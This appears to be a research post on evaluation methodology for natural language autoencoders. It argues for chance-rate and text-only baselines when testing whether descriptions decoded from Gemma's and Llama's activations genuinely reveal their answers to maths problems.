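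With six numbers per description, chance alone would produce Gemma's 47% on wrong outputs if the pool held 13 plausible answers. The real pool size is unknown and differs between problems. Some answers are also more likely than others, so a description full of small whole numbers will do better than m/M if those are common outputs.

Requiring a description to single out the answer largely avoids this problem. A description can single out only one number, so listing more numbers doesn't raise the chance rate, which stays at 1/M if all answers are equally likely. But the graders knew the target model's output, and a grader looking for 15 may find it more prominent than one who isn't. A safer method is to have a judge name the number without knowing the output, and one guess would be enough for the maths problems. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing,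 2026) uses this method for the twenty secret words, but allows the judge three guesses, which raises the chance rate to as much as 15%.

### Scoring a description against another problem's answer

An evaluator can measure the chance rate for mentions without knowing M, by checking each description for the outputs of other problems. Let c(i, j) be 1 if the description for problem i contains the output for problem j, and 0 otherwise. The real score is the average of c(i, i). With n problems, the chance rate is the average over all mismatched pairs:

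b = Σ c(i, j) / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j

Four of the published descriptions show how this works. The first three are those in the table of grades, and the fourth comes from a problem about three-digit numbers, where Gemma's output was 10.

| Description for the problem with output | Contains 6? | Contains 15? | Contains 200? | Contains 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
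| 15 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 200 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 10 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

All four descriptions contain their own output, but in two of the twelve mismatched pairs the description also contains the other problem's output, so b is 0.17. Four hand-picked examples can't give a usable estimate. The 123 easiest problems would give 15,006 mismatched pairs, which the pattern search could check in seconds. The result would account for the length of the descriptions, the numbers the decoder produces most often and the uneven spread of outputs. Mismatched pairs that share an output should stay in, because common answers also raise the score of blind guessing.

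This is the swap test without generating any new descriptions. An autoencoder always gets the same prompt, so injecting another problem's activation would produce that problem's description, which the evaluator already has.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran this kind of control on the secret words. They had autoencoders describe the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, then counted how often the descriptions named other models' secrets. This was rare for most words, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the cases where it was not the secret, counting a case if any of four descriptions contained it. An average over all the words would hide this, so the chance rate needs to be reported separately for each answer. Among the maths outputs, 4 may also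 appear often in descriptions when it is not the answer, while 561 almost certainly doesn't.

A random other problem is also an easy comparison. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds activations to judge competing descriptions. The real description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat copies of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points, chance rate 50%). A wrong number in an otherwise accurate description is the same kind of error. The maths control should therefore also pair each problem with a similar one, such as another remainder problem, to distinguish a decoder that recovers the output from one that recovers only the sort of number to expect.

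The appendices to the maths evaluation don't include this control for mentions. The closest thing is a check on the graders. Hu and Greenblatt took the problems that Gemma got wrong and told the graders that it had output the correct answer. This swaps in a different number, but one from the same problem. The grades mostly changed as they should, though in five cases the graders had apparently been reluctant to say that a description pointed to the correct answer when Gemma had given another one.

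The main results include 78 easy problems that Gemma got wrong. The descriptions mention its actual output in 47% of these cases and the correct answer in 24%. For Llama, the figures are 38% and 10%. These gaps are unlikely to be sampling noise, so the descriptions do mention the actual output more often than another number that fits the problem. But the 24% may overstate or understate the chance rate. Gemma may have represented the correct answer internally before outputting a different one, which would raise the figure. A model that is guessing also probably outputs common numbers, which are the easiest to match by luck, so the chance rate for its actual output could be higher than 24%.

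Hu and Greenblatt did use a mismatched control in another experiment. They edited apparent mistakes out of Gemma's descriptions and converted the edits into changes to its activations. Gemma then answered 11 of 65 problems correctly, compared with 10 of 65 when they used the change from a randomly chosen other problem.

The same control would help when graders look for methods instead of numbers. Bazzani and Mossing applied autoencoders for Qwen3-8B to 4,913 maths problems and counted a success if any of five descriptions mentioned a technique that could plausibly have produced the answer. Hu and Greenblatt warn that accepting any plausible method inflates the score, because descriptions often include several irrelevant ones. For example, "factoring a quadratic" would suit many algebra problems, and giving the judge a description from another problem would show how often such matches happen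 by chance.

### Guessing the answer from the problem

A score far above the mismatched rate wouldn't prove that the decoder had read the output. The decoder might have recovered the problem through text inversion and solved it itself. The mismatched control can't detect this, because an answer reached this way is also specific to the problem. This is plausible because the decoder first learns to summarize the text leading up to an activation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe.

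This kind of guessing works much better on correct outputs. A decoder that solves the problem matches the target model's output whenever that output is correct, but it can match a wrong output only by making the same mistake. Suppose the decoder reads only the problem, solves 42% of the problems that Gemma solves, and never repeats Gemma's mistakes. It would single out 42% of the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones, which are the scores for Gemma on the easy problems.

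The same pattern could appear if the decoder is actually reading the activations. A model may represent one number strongly when it has computed the answer, and several weakly when it hasn't. The problems it gets right also tend to be easier. The difference between correct and wrong outputs therefore doesn't show which explanation is true.

Wrong outputs that a description singles out are better evidence of reading. Descriptions single out 8 of Llama's 78 wrong outputs on the easy problems and 26 of Gemma's 763 on the full set. The decoder may be able to guess even these, because it starts as a copy of the target model and may make the same mistakes. In an extreme case from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong on multiple-choice tests, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement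 is probably lower when the answer can be any number.

Gemma's output of 10 shows how hard the two accounts are to separate. The problem is to count the three-digit numbers whose digits are distinct primes in increasing order. There are four prime digits, so the answer is the number of ways to choose 3 from 4, which is 4. The description mentions choosing 3 from 5, which gives 10. Gemma may have miscounted the prime digits, or the decoder may have made the same mistake while solving the problem itself.

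Containment can also miss a revealing description. On another problem, Gemma wrongly answered 561, the smallest Carmichael number (a composite number that passes a common test for primes). The description mentions Carmichael numbers but never 561, so the pattern search doesn't count it. However, Claude Opus easily guessed this wrong answer without seeing the description.

Other experiments by Hu and Greenblatt give some support to the guessing account. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten invented descriptions let the autoencoder rebuild the activation as accurately as the real description did. A single invented description usually did worse, so the real ones may contain extra information. They also gave an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B the activations from the problem text. The oracle wrote convincing solutions with the right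 answer about as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong, which suggests that the oracle was solving the problem itself.

The autoencoders' descriptions rarely restate a problem accurately, and a decoder that can't recover the numbers can't calculate with them. But the decoder may recover more than it writes. When the researchers varied the price in the soup problem, Gemma's autoencoder captured some of the difference, while Qwen's seemed to capture none of it.

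The invented descriptions could provide the missing text-only baseline. An evaluator would run the same pattern search on the invented and real descriptions and compare the results, keeping the count of distinct numbers equal. A copy of the target model should write the invented descriptions, because it is more likely than Sonnet to repeat the target's mistakes. If these descriptions mentioned Gemma's wrong outputs nearly 47% of the time, the real descriptions' score would not be evidence that the decoder reads outputs from activations.
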